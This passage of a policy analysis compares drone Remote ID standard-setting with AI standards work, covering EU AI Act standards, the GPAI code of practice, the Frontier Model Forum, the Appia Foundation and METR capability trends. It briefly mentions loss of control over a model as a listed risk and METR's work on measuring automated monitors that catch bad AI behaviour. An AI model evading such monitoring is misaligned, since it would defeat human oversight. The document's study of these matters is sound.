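Suppose a disability organisation reads a draft standard on bias and points out that its tests miss a common way recruitment software screens out disabled applicants. Even if everyone on the committee agreed, the first edition could still appear with the gap. If the Commission then cited it, companies that followed it would have the presumption of conformity until a new edition replaced it. A sympathetic national body could vote no, but only on the whole draft, including the parts it wanted.

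The Commission's comments come at a better time, because its officials assess each requested draft before the enquiry opens. There is little point in consulting the public on a text that the Commission would refuse to cite.

CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and said it had to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness and consensus. It had consulted the Annex III organisations, though that does not mean they agreed. ETUC reports that Commission representatives supported the decision at JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting in November. Participants there also saw a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments.

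Several JTC 21 members objected to the measures, warning that they could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS. CMS does not say how many objected or who employed them. Companies also had reason to worry, because a firm that designs its compliance work around a first edition may soon have to redo some of it. CMS advised its clients to expect late changes and early revisions.

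Restricting the drafting group to active experts favours people whose employers could pay for years of committee work. The nine consumer specialists whom ANEC began preparing in 2025 had probably joined too late to be chosen. The restriction does not exclude civil society as such, however. For example, an employee of the non-profit SaferAI is an editor of the risk management standard.

### Which standards had appeared by late 2026

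EN 18286, the quality management standard, came out first. The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering website Ingenieros.es. The next table compares the plans ETUC reported in December 2025 with the July 2026 position listed in a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

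| Subject | Plan in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry to close on 22 January 2026 | Published |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry to open on 23 January 2026 | Draft |
| Risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December | Draft |
| Datasets | Working draft by early 2026 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | New version before Christmas | Draft |

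EN 18286 is weak evidence that the October measures worked. It was almost ready for enquiry when the boards met, so it was probably not one of the six delayed drafts. The standard was adopted nearly six months after the enquiry ended. That left enough time for an eight-week formal vote, so the dates do not show whether CEN and CENELEC skipped it.

The standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still a draft in July, although a 12-week enquiry that opened on schedule would have ended in mid-April. Dropping the vote could save only eight weeks, and most of the delay came from writing the drafts and reconciling the comments on them. Using a small drafting group was therefore likely to save more time than dropping the vote, although the vote was the more visible safeguard.

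The standards have since become less urgent. On 19 November 2025, a month after the boards met, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should apply only once standards and other support were available. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, and the first high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027. If CEN and CENELEC published the remaining standards at the end of 2026, companies would have about 11 months to prepare. If a formal vote were held first, they would still have about nine. Companies could reasonably argue that they need all 11, because they have to test their systems, write documentation and in some cases find an outside assessor.

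### How the code of practice was written

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice, three months before the duties for general-purpose models began.

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the working group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald led the group on identifying and assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake led the one on governance. Marta Ziosi, who has studied AI standards with Roberts, was a vice-chair in Samwald's group.

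Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, public bodies and civil society registered for the first plenary on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March. After each draft, participants sent written comments and met online in working groups. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Office justified these workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to the developers. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that the workshops gave large companies a structural advantage. They reported that civil society participants had little time to speak in the main meetings and often had to rely on an online tool to submit questions and vote on them.

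The FAA had ruled out discussing the proposed Remote ID rule at its private meetings with the Cohort, whereas the developers' workshops were about the text of the code.

### External evaluation of models

The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The first draft asked developers of these models to arrange independent expert testing before release where appropriate, which would have given them considerable discretion.

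By March 2025 the chairs had made this much firmer. The third draft required developers to obtain an independent external assessment of a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market, with some exceptions. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objected that external risk assessments were burdensome. Many AI safety organisations wanted to keep them because a company racing to release a model is a poor judge of the model's safety.

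The final text kept external evaluation but narrowed it from the whole risk assessment to tests of the model. A developer can skip this evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

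The second exception could matter a great deal, because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous biological knowledge. But without it, a shortage of evaluators could keep a model off the market even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

### The list of risks

The first draft named six systemic risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
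- the use of models to automate AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft, every developer had to assess only four of these risks. Automated AI research and discrimination were no longer on the compulsory list, and the chairs put risks to fundamental rights among the optional ones.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that addressing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become voluntary. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the process after the third draft because it thought the code did too little to protect access to reliable information.

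Both sides could find support in the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination does not fit that requirement easily, since much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition covers harm to fundamental rights, and the Act's introductory recitals mention harmful bias and discrimination among the possible risks of these models.

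The final code kept the four compulsory risks and also required developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A company that follows the code must therefore consider whether its model could cause large-scale discrimination, but it can conclude that this is not a systemic risk. The code already classifies cyberattacks and biological weapons as systemic risks, so the company has no such choice about them.

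### What the drafts reveal about influence

Anyone could read the successive drafts for free, so outsiders can see which provisions changed and when. This is an advantage over JTC 21, whose working drafts are confidential. The reasons for the changes are harder to determine, because the chairs received hundreds of comments and only some participants published theirs.

Taking discrimination off the compulsory list suited companies that wanted fewer duties, but it also followed from one reading of the Act, which the chairs might have adopted without any pressure. The external evaluation requirement is hard to explain as a simple victory for companies, because the chairs made it stricter between the first and third drafts and kept it in the end. Its exceptions could reflect lobbying, the shortage of evaluators, or both. The broader search for risks in the final text could be a response to the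 protests in March, but the timing alone does not prove it.

Companies had a source of influence that other participants, such as children's charities, lacked. The code was voluntary and would have meant little if the leading developers had refused to sign, so companies' comments carried an implicit threat of refusal.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had refused in July, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Google signed but said it was still concerned that the code and the Act could slow AI in Europe.

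### Interpretation after the code was finished

Some of the code's detail came later. In Commitment 8, developers agree to decide who within the company is responsible for four parts of managing systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage a healthy attitude to risk.

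The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code, sets out how developers should interpret these promises. It focuses on the four responsibilities because they most needed clarification. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist.

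A developer could reasonably treat the checklist as a guide to what regulators will expect. If so, some of the practical content of Commitment 8 will come from a report written after the participants had sent their last comments on the code. In November 2025 the Commission began using the same kind of process for a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, ETUC reports.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reports

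The Frontier Model Forum's series of technical reports covers how to put frontier AI safety frameworks into practice. In these frameworks, developers explain how they will recognise and manage severe risks. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Twelve developers had published theirs when the Forum announced the series.

The Forum describes five common elements of a framework. A developer identifies the severe risks, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests whether a model has reached them, and introduces safeguards if it has. It also decides who in the company is accountable and how outsiders can check its work. The first report covers the tests, which the Forum calls frontier capability assessments. The Forum planned further reports on risk categories and thresholds, safeguards, and third-party assessments.

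Developers agree on this outline but differ considerably in how they apply it. If each company tests for biological knowledge differently, a regulator cannot easily compare the results. The Forum wants to make practice more consistent and to support later work on formal standards. It is well placed to do this because few outsiders know how much staff time a test takes or how easily a safeguard fails.

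The Forum traces the frameworks to a September 2023 proposal by METR, a non-profit evaluator, and to Anthropic's policy of the same month, so the idea came partly from outside the companies. But the Forum decides what goes into its own reports. Although it invites researchers and organisations to get in touch, they have no vote or right to a reply.

These reports are not standards, but they could still acquire legal force in California. A developer could cite one as an industry-consensus best practice in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and if it promised to follow the report, it would have to do so. Companies could therefore make their shared advice legally binding on those that adopted it, without consulting the public on the text.

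### Who belongs to the Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026. Appia is part of its Joint Development Foundation, which gives companies a legal structure for writing specifications together.

Appia had 13 initial members. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm supply AI models or the technology behind them. Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens use AI in their products and services. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia sells tools for managing AI compliance, and Armilla AI insures against AI risks. None of the 13 is a consumer group, trade union or university.

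Whether this membership is balanced depends on how one classifies the industrial companies. Under ASTM's interest categories, only four of the 13 are producers if "producer" means a supplier of general-purpose AI technology. If the term also covers companies that sell products containing AI, as many as ten could be producers, and Appia would fail ASTM's test of balance. In either case, nobody represents job applicants or borrowers. Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, said at the launch that people affected by decisions about loans, schools and jobs deserve to know that AI systems have been properly assessed.

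The Appia Foundation says its members write specifications in working groups open to all of them. It has steering, general and contributor members. General members help set the direction of all the work, while contributors take part in the areas that matter to them. A steering committee decides whether Appia should develop or own certification schemes. Appia also plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, but advisers do not normally have the final say on a text.

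Appia's FAQ gives neither its fees nor its voting rules, which are probably in its membership agreement and charters. The Joint Development Foundation's *Project Charter*, written for a different project, comes with an agreement that binds members to the charter and to the terms of each working group they join. A charity considering joining Appia would need the equivalent documents to find out whether a steering member's vote counts for more than the charity's.

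Appia's first publication was a white paper. One of its members, Nemko Digital (2026), said detailed specifications would follow in August 2026, with a webinar in September and a conference or round table in the autumn. Appia encouraged organisations to join early because drafting in the coming months would "shape AI conformity for years".

### How Appia could affect conformity assessment

Appia's specifications have one layer that describes what an organisation must do and another that describes how an assessor can check it. They build on standards from ISO, IEC and other bodies, much as ASTM's F3586-22 built on F3411. Unlike F3586-22, which needed the FAA's acceptance, an Appia specification does not need a regulator's approval. Appia describes conformity with a specification as a technical result with no legal status in itself.

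The specifications are modular, so each company demonstrates only what relates to its own part of a system. For example, if a firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model, the model developer would first show that it meets the criteria for the model. The recruitment firm could then rely on that evidence and have an assessor check only its own changes, its data and how employers use the tool. Appia calls this "evidence pass-through".

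This could save a lot of repeated work, especially for small firms that cannot test a large model themselves. But if the criteria for the model do not require testing how it handles CVs written by people with limited English, every recruitment tool built on it could inherit any weakness there, and each assessor might assume that somebody else had checked. Each company remains accountable for its own role, but an applicant may struggle to find out which one should have run the test.

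If insurers charged less for AI systems that met Appia's criteria, or refused to cover those that didn't, many companies would probably treat the criteria as compulsory even without a law. Dawson (2026) explains in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* that an insurer needs to estimate how likely each kind of failure is and how much damage it would do. Benchmark scores and company policies are poor evidence for this because they seldom show how a system behaves in use. Dawson points to Underwriters Laboratories, which was founded in 1894 with support from fire insurers to test electrical products.

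Several members would gain commercially from this. Nemko sells assessments, Armilla sells insurance, and the model developers would be subject to the criteria they help write. These interests are inseparable from the members' expertise, as they were for the drone manufacturers at ASTM. They are a reason to include someone with different interests when members decide, for example, how much evidence a model developer has to pass on.

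Appia may also return to the formal system, since it says some of its specifications could become standards if the relevant bodies adopt them. The Joint Development Foundation has already taken specifications to ISO and IEC this way. One of them, OpenChain, covers open-source licence compliance and became an international standard in 2020. National bodies would vote on such a text, but companies would have settled much of its content before most of those bodies saw it.

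The formal bodies are already working on AI assessment. SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment are preparing ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to designing certification schemes for AI, and JTC 21 has its own draft on conformity assessment for the AI Act. Dawson wants AI certification to be consistent with ISO's established model. If Appia finishes first, assessors may start using its criteria, which would make it harder for the formal committees to choose different ones.

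### Speed, expertise and access

The code of practice took much less time than the standards. Its final text came just over nine months after the first plenary, while the Commission requested the AI Act standards in May 2023 and cited the first one 41 months later. Frontier AI changes so fast that a document that takes three years to write may describe tests nobody still uses, so speed matters for safety as well as for commercial reasons.

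The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the code, because the code is less detailed than a technical standard and the Commission was still explaining one of its commitments in October 2026. The October measures at CEN and CENELEC also postpone some work by leaving comments for a second edition. Some of the time saved before publication is therefore spent afterwards. People who want to influence the result have to keep following it, which is easier for a company with permanent staff than for a charity with a one-year grant.

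Developers' expertise is a good reason to involve them closely, but the code shows that they do not have to write the text. Its chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers, could question the companies without giving them the final decision. In the Forum and Appia, the companies with this expertise also write the documents.

The informal texts are easier to obtain than most standards. The code is free, and Appia promises that its specifications will be too, though following them in full may require access to ISO or IEC standards under those bodies' terms. But outsiders have less power to contest the informal texts. A person who writes a good objection to ASTM can oblige a committee to vote on it, while the code's chairs, the Forum and Appia have no comparable duty to an outsider.

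Large companies can also raise the same point in more groups. Besides Appia and the Forum, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's participation in SC 42, in a consortium led by NIST, and in five other industry or technical groups. The article presents this as a way to turn lessons from frontier development into practices that governments and independent assessors can use. It also lets OpenAI take a proposal that fails in one group to another. ETUC's representative, by contrast, found that taking part in JTC 21 alone was a full-time job.

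## Differences between drones and frontier AI that limit the comparison

The Remote ID committees had to agree on a short radio message that any suitable receiver could read, whereas a committee on frontier AI has to agree on how a company should decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Outsiders may find it harder to influence that kind of standard, and the table lists six differences that affect how much influence they can have.

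| Feature | Small drones | Frontier AI | Exclusion in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The FAA, which can ground aircraft | Newer offices with uneven powers | More likely in the US, less clear in the EU |
| Requirements | Mostly measurable | Mostly judgements about risk | More likely |
| Producers | Many firms with conflicting interests | A few large developers | More likely |
| Test data | Anyone nearby can record a broadcast | Developers hold the most revealing evidence | More likely |
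| Affected public | Includes organised hobbyists | Nearly everyone, mostly unorganised | More likely for individuals, less likely for campaign groups |
| Pace | About six years from committee to compliance | Models change within months | More likely on balance |

### A regulator that can ground aircraft

The FAA, created in 1958, can ground unsafe aircraft, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019, and it decides how safe an airliner must be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the FAA's limit of less than one failure per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. But that figure comes from 1988 guidance on airliners, and Remote ID had no comparable target.

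AI had no regulator in this role when Campos and colleagues wrote, so each developer in effect set its own tolerance for risk through its choice of safeguards. Governments have more power now. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model and can fine one that refuses. The US Commerce Department made Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models in June 2026. But neither the Commission nor the US government has published a tolerable rate of catastrophe for AI.

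A regulator helps outsiders most when it has to publish its plans. The American Civil Liberties Union had no seat on the FAA's 2017 committee, but it could object to the proposed rule, and the FAA had to respond to significant objections. Americans who dislike the INCITS framework for frontier AI will have no such chance to object unless an agency proposes to adopt the framework. Europeans have more chances to influence a standard when the Commission requests it, but the Commission has requested none for frontier models.

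### Measurable requirements and judgements about risk

Under Part 89, a drone must send its identification message at least once a second and report its position to within 100 feet, 95% of the time. The FAA told manufacturers to make the range as long as radio law allows, but set no minimum. An outsider with a receiver can check most of these requirements.

Frontier AI companies mostly describe their limits in words. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with established risk management standards. The standards included ISO 31000, which covers risk in any organisation, ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. Some of the researchers also write AI standards, so they had reason to see value in standards, but they found gaps in both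 the frameworks and the standards.

| Question | Company frameworks | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks should a company look for? | Usually a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | Whatever a systematic search finds |
| How much risk is too much? | Capability thresholds, often illustrated by a catastrophic scenario | Criteria based on likelihood and consequences |
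| How should it analyse a risk? | Mainly by testing the model, with early signs triggering deeper tests | By several methods, with the results converted into a level of risk |
| Who else is involved? | Outside experts and, at some companies, outside testers | People consulted for their views, but rarely outside testers |
| What should it do about a risk? | Specific measures, such as misuse filters and staged release | General steps, with reasons for each choice and a check on the remaining risk |

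The companies' thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI has "high" and "critical" levels, while Anthropic loosely modelled its levels on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the same level meant the same risk in biology as in cybersecurity, even within one company.

OpenAI also measures "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. If other developers have already released dangerous models, one more may add little risk by this measure. The measured risk therefore depends heavily on who chooses the baseline, and at present each company chooses its own.

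This makes exclusion more likely and more serious. A hobbyist left out of a committee can still test a drone against a numerical limit, but someone left out of a discussion about what "severe" risk means has to accept the developer's interpretation or persuade a regulator to question it.

Campos and colleagues propose a way to make such limits measurable. Somebody, ideally a regulator, first sets a risk tolerance, such as a yearly chance of no more than 10% that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then estimate which test results would indicate that a model would exceed this tolerance without safeguards, and how well safeguards would have to work to keep the risk within it. For example, if they put the yearly chance at 40% without safeguards, the safeguards would have to prevent at least three-quarters of the expected attacks. A developer that could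 not achieve this would have to pause development.

An outsider could check a developer against limits like these more easily than against a description of a catastrophe. But the numbers would still come from expert estimates, so a company that chose the experts could influence the limits without sitting on any committee.

### Few producers and private data

Without a common standard, police might have needed a different receiver for every brand of drone, so drone makers needed to agree on one. AI developers can sell their models without agreeing on any safety test. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other AI companies were largely absent from the standards bodies, partly for this reason. OpenAI now takes part in SC 42, so that finding is out of date for at least one company.

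The drone industry was also more divided over Remote ID. DJI wanted a simple broadcast, while network firms wanted an internet service they could sell, so hobbyists who opposed the internet requirement had a powerful ally in DJI. Frontier AI developers sell similar products to similar customers, which gives outsiders fewer disagreements to exploit. But they do not always act together. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which most of its Western rivals signed.

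Having few producers helps outsiders in one way, because a campaign group can follow a dozen companies more easily than several hundred. It also helps those companies agree on guidance among themselves, as they do in the Frontier Model Forum. Customers are unlikely to balance the companies' influence. In some industries one dominant buyer can make its suppliers get certified, but Roberts and Ziosi point out that AI companies' customers are spread across the whole economy.

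AI developers also hold the best evidence, whereas anyone can buy a drone, fly it and record what it transmits. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that important evidence is missing but cannot check it.

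Other developers publish more than Anthropic. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, praises OpenAI for releasing detailed data on how its staff use AI, says Google is starting to do the same, and calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible. Outsiders can also test any publicly released model, but not models that a company uses only internally, which a standard for frontier risk would also have to cover. A committee member without access to those internal models would struggle to show that a proposed safeguard fails.

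### Organised hobbyists and a diffuse public

Hobbyists already owned the equipment the FAA wanted to regulate, so they could work out what the rule would cost them. They had local clubs, a national association and enough practical knowledge to correct the agency on details.

Frontier AI has no obvious counterpart to the Academy of Model Aeronautics. A job applicant rejected by an AI system may never learn that the company used one. Someone who might die in an epidemic started with an AI model's help need not be a user. The nearest equivalent to the Academy's hobbyists may be people who download open models and adapt them on their own computers. They would notice if a rule written for large companies were impractical for everyone else, but they are only a small part of the affected public.

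Many of the people affected also live in countries with little influence on the standards. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that ISO and IEC members from the Global South often abstained because they had not followed the work closely enough.

Professional campaign groups are better placed in JTC 21 than privacy groups were in the FAA's 2017 committee, so organised interests are less likely to be excluded from AI standards work, at least in Europe. But a few professionals do not replace tens of thousands of letters from people who use the technology every weekend.

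### The pace of change

Remote ID took about six years to go from the 2017 committee to the date when operators had to comply. Drones improved in that time, but a message giving a drone's identity and position was as useful at the end as at the beginning. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may become useless much sooner, because newer models can all pass it or fail in ways it does not cover.

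METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. Its researchers give models tasks, mostly in software, and estimate each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

In November 2026, METR reported that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. It had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

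Horizons would grow roughly a thousandfold in six years if they doubled every seven months, and about a millionfold if they doubled every 3.6 months. The trend may not last, so neither number is a forecast, but a committee that worked at the speed of Remote ID would publish a standard for models very different from those that existed when it started.

One known weakness of the measure is that equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

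The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less reliable, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Naam's objection is more basic. He estimates that the best models in September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. At the same success rate, his figures from data inside OpenAI and Google put the horizon on real work at about 12 minutes and nine minutes respectively. He reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a separate capability index, and he acknowledges that critics question the choice of index and think some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, the gap is so large that a standard treating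 METR's horizon as a direct measure of what a model can do in an office or laboratory would be hard to justify.

Models are also worse at judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So AI may not yet help committees much in writing the new tests they need, even as it makes their existing ones obsolete.

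On balance, rapid change probably makes exclusion more likely. It gives committees a reason to use fast-track procedures, which Roberts and Ziosi warn can let companies capture a standard because fewer people scrutinise it. Frequent revisions also give latecomers more chances to influence the text, but only groups with lasting funds can use most of those chances.

### The case for leaving the frontier to others

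Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional standards bodies should not try to standardise frontier AI. They interviewed 50 people, chosen for variety. Some wrote standards in the established bodies, some worked for rival organisations, and some used standards in government or business. The range mattered because people who write standards tend to favour them. One interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

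The interviews focused on fairness in large language models, and Roberts and Ziosi do not present this case as representative of AI as a whole. Interviewees thought well of the bodies' reputation and procedures, and one called AI the most diverse standards work they had taken part in. Besides the cost and time of taking part, they described three problems:

- **Adoption:** Few companies use the international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 a partial exception. Models change so often that a certificate could soon lose its value.
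- **Values:** Countries disagree about what is fair. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that it would be illegal in Britain to use a standard based on this rule.

- **Speed:** An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. Many existing methods for reducing bias also suit systems that sort people into categories, and work less well for models that write text.

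Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses. In one, new organisations could replace the old ones, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when ISO's internet standards won little support. But companies wanted internet standards because their networks had to connect, whereas they need outside pressure to adopt safety standards. The established bodies also already have links to governments and certifiers. In another, those bodies could speed up their procedures, but this would weaken scrutiny and they would probably still be too slow.

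They prefer a division of labour. Standards bodies would mostly use rules about management and process to handle "trailing-edge" issues, on which good practice is well established. Newer organisations would write the "leading-edge" technical detail and update it often. For example, a standard could require a company to test its model, and a benchmark from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, could supply the test.

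Disagreement over values limits the comparison less for the worst AI risks than for fairness. Governments disagree about discrimination law, but hardly any would defend a model that helped terrorists make a pathogen. The speed of AI development is a stronger reason to doubt the comparison, because dangerous capabilities can appear with a new model.

The proposal could also make exclusion worse. Much of the protection a standard gives people depends on the details of its tests, and the newer organisations, unlike ASTM, are rarely required to answer objections. If a company-led group writes those details, a charity might have a say in the general rule but not in the tests that decide whether a model passes.

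NIST is trying an approach between the two with its "Zero Drafts" project, listed in *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). The agency gathers views widely and writes a preliminary text for a standards body to develop. This could let people contribute without years of committee work, though some civil society interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that only full participation would give them real influence.

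### What the INCITS project tests

Roberts and Ziosi say standards bodies should avoid specific emerging risks. The frontier AI project at INCITS appears to go against this advice, because ANSI describes it as a framework for risks unique to the most advanced models. INCITS, an accredited American standards developer, has therefore decided that the subject is ready for at least some consensus work.

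If the framework takes 18 to 36 months from ANSI's announcement in June 2026, it will be finished between December 2027 and June 2029. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would double between five and ten times in that period. A list of benchmark scores would be out of date on publication, but a requirement that named executives answer for risk, or that a company explain its thresholds, would not.

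Ziosi and colleagues mostly recommend requirements of the second kind. They want future standards to make companies define risk, justify their thresholds, connect test results to likelihood and severity, and state what would trigger outside testing. A framework built on these recommendations would fit the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi propose, even though it would cover frontier AI. The project is evidence against keeping standards bodies away from frontier AI altogether, but not against Roberts and Ziosi's narrower point about technical detail.

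That detail is also far from settled. In late 2025 METR was still developing ways to measure how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour by AI, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). INCITS could reasonably require a company to monitor its models, but mandating a single method of measuring the monitors would be premature.

### The case for consensus standards at the frontier

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argued for consensus standards in an essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They argued that American lawmakers often take technical safety rules from private standards, so lawmakers may have nothing suitable to adopt if nobody turns good AI safety practice into standards. Even without a law, standards could help by giving the public a minimum to judge developers against and by making good practices easier to copy. American competition law also gives some protection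 to genuine standards work, which reduces the legal risk when rival laboratories cooperate on safety.

They did not think the existing bodies would do this well by default. They acknowledged that industry might capture the process, that it could be slow, and that the finished standards often cost money. They proposed that AI safety researchers join the committees and, if that proved inadequate, that someone set up a new body. It would concentrate on advanced AI, publish its standards free, revise them very quickly and state how far each one reduces the worst risks. It would have ANSI accreditation, and it would require companies to search for problems so that nobody could call a system safe just because it had passed a checklist.

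No current effort clearly meets all these conditions. The INCITS project has the accreditation and the focus, but how seriously it treats the worst risks will depend on who joins. The Appia Foundation promises free specifications, but it covers AI in general and none of its first 13 members is a safety organisation.

In a comment on the essay, someone who had written an earlier report on AI standards raised a further difficulty. Standards rarely influence the leading companies in a field, because they mostly spread practices those companies have already developed. Standards can bring weaker companies up to an acceptable level, but a new danger will probably appear first at a leading company, before any standard covers it.

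The comparison by Ziosi and colleagues found that the leading AI companies are ahead of the standards in testing models, but behind long-established practice elsewhere in estimating how likely a harm is and explaining why a remaining risk is acceptable. A committee could require these estimates and explanations without predicting the next model, but it would need members willing to insist on them when the developers consider them too difficult or too revealing.
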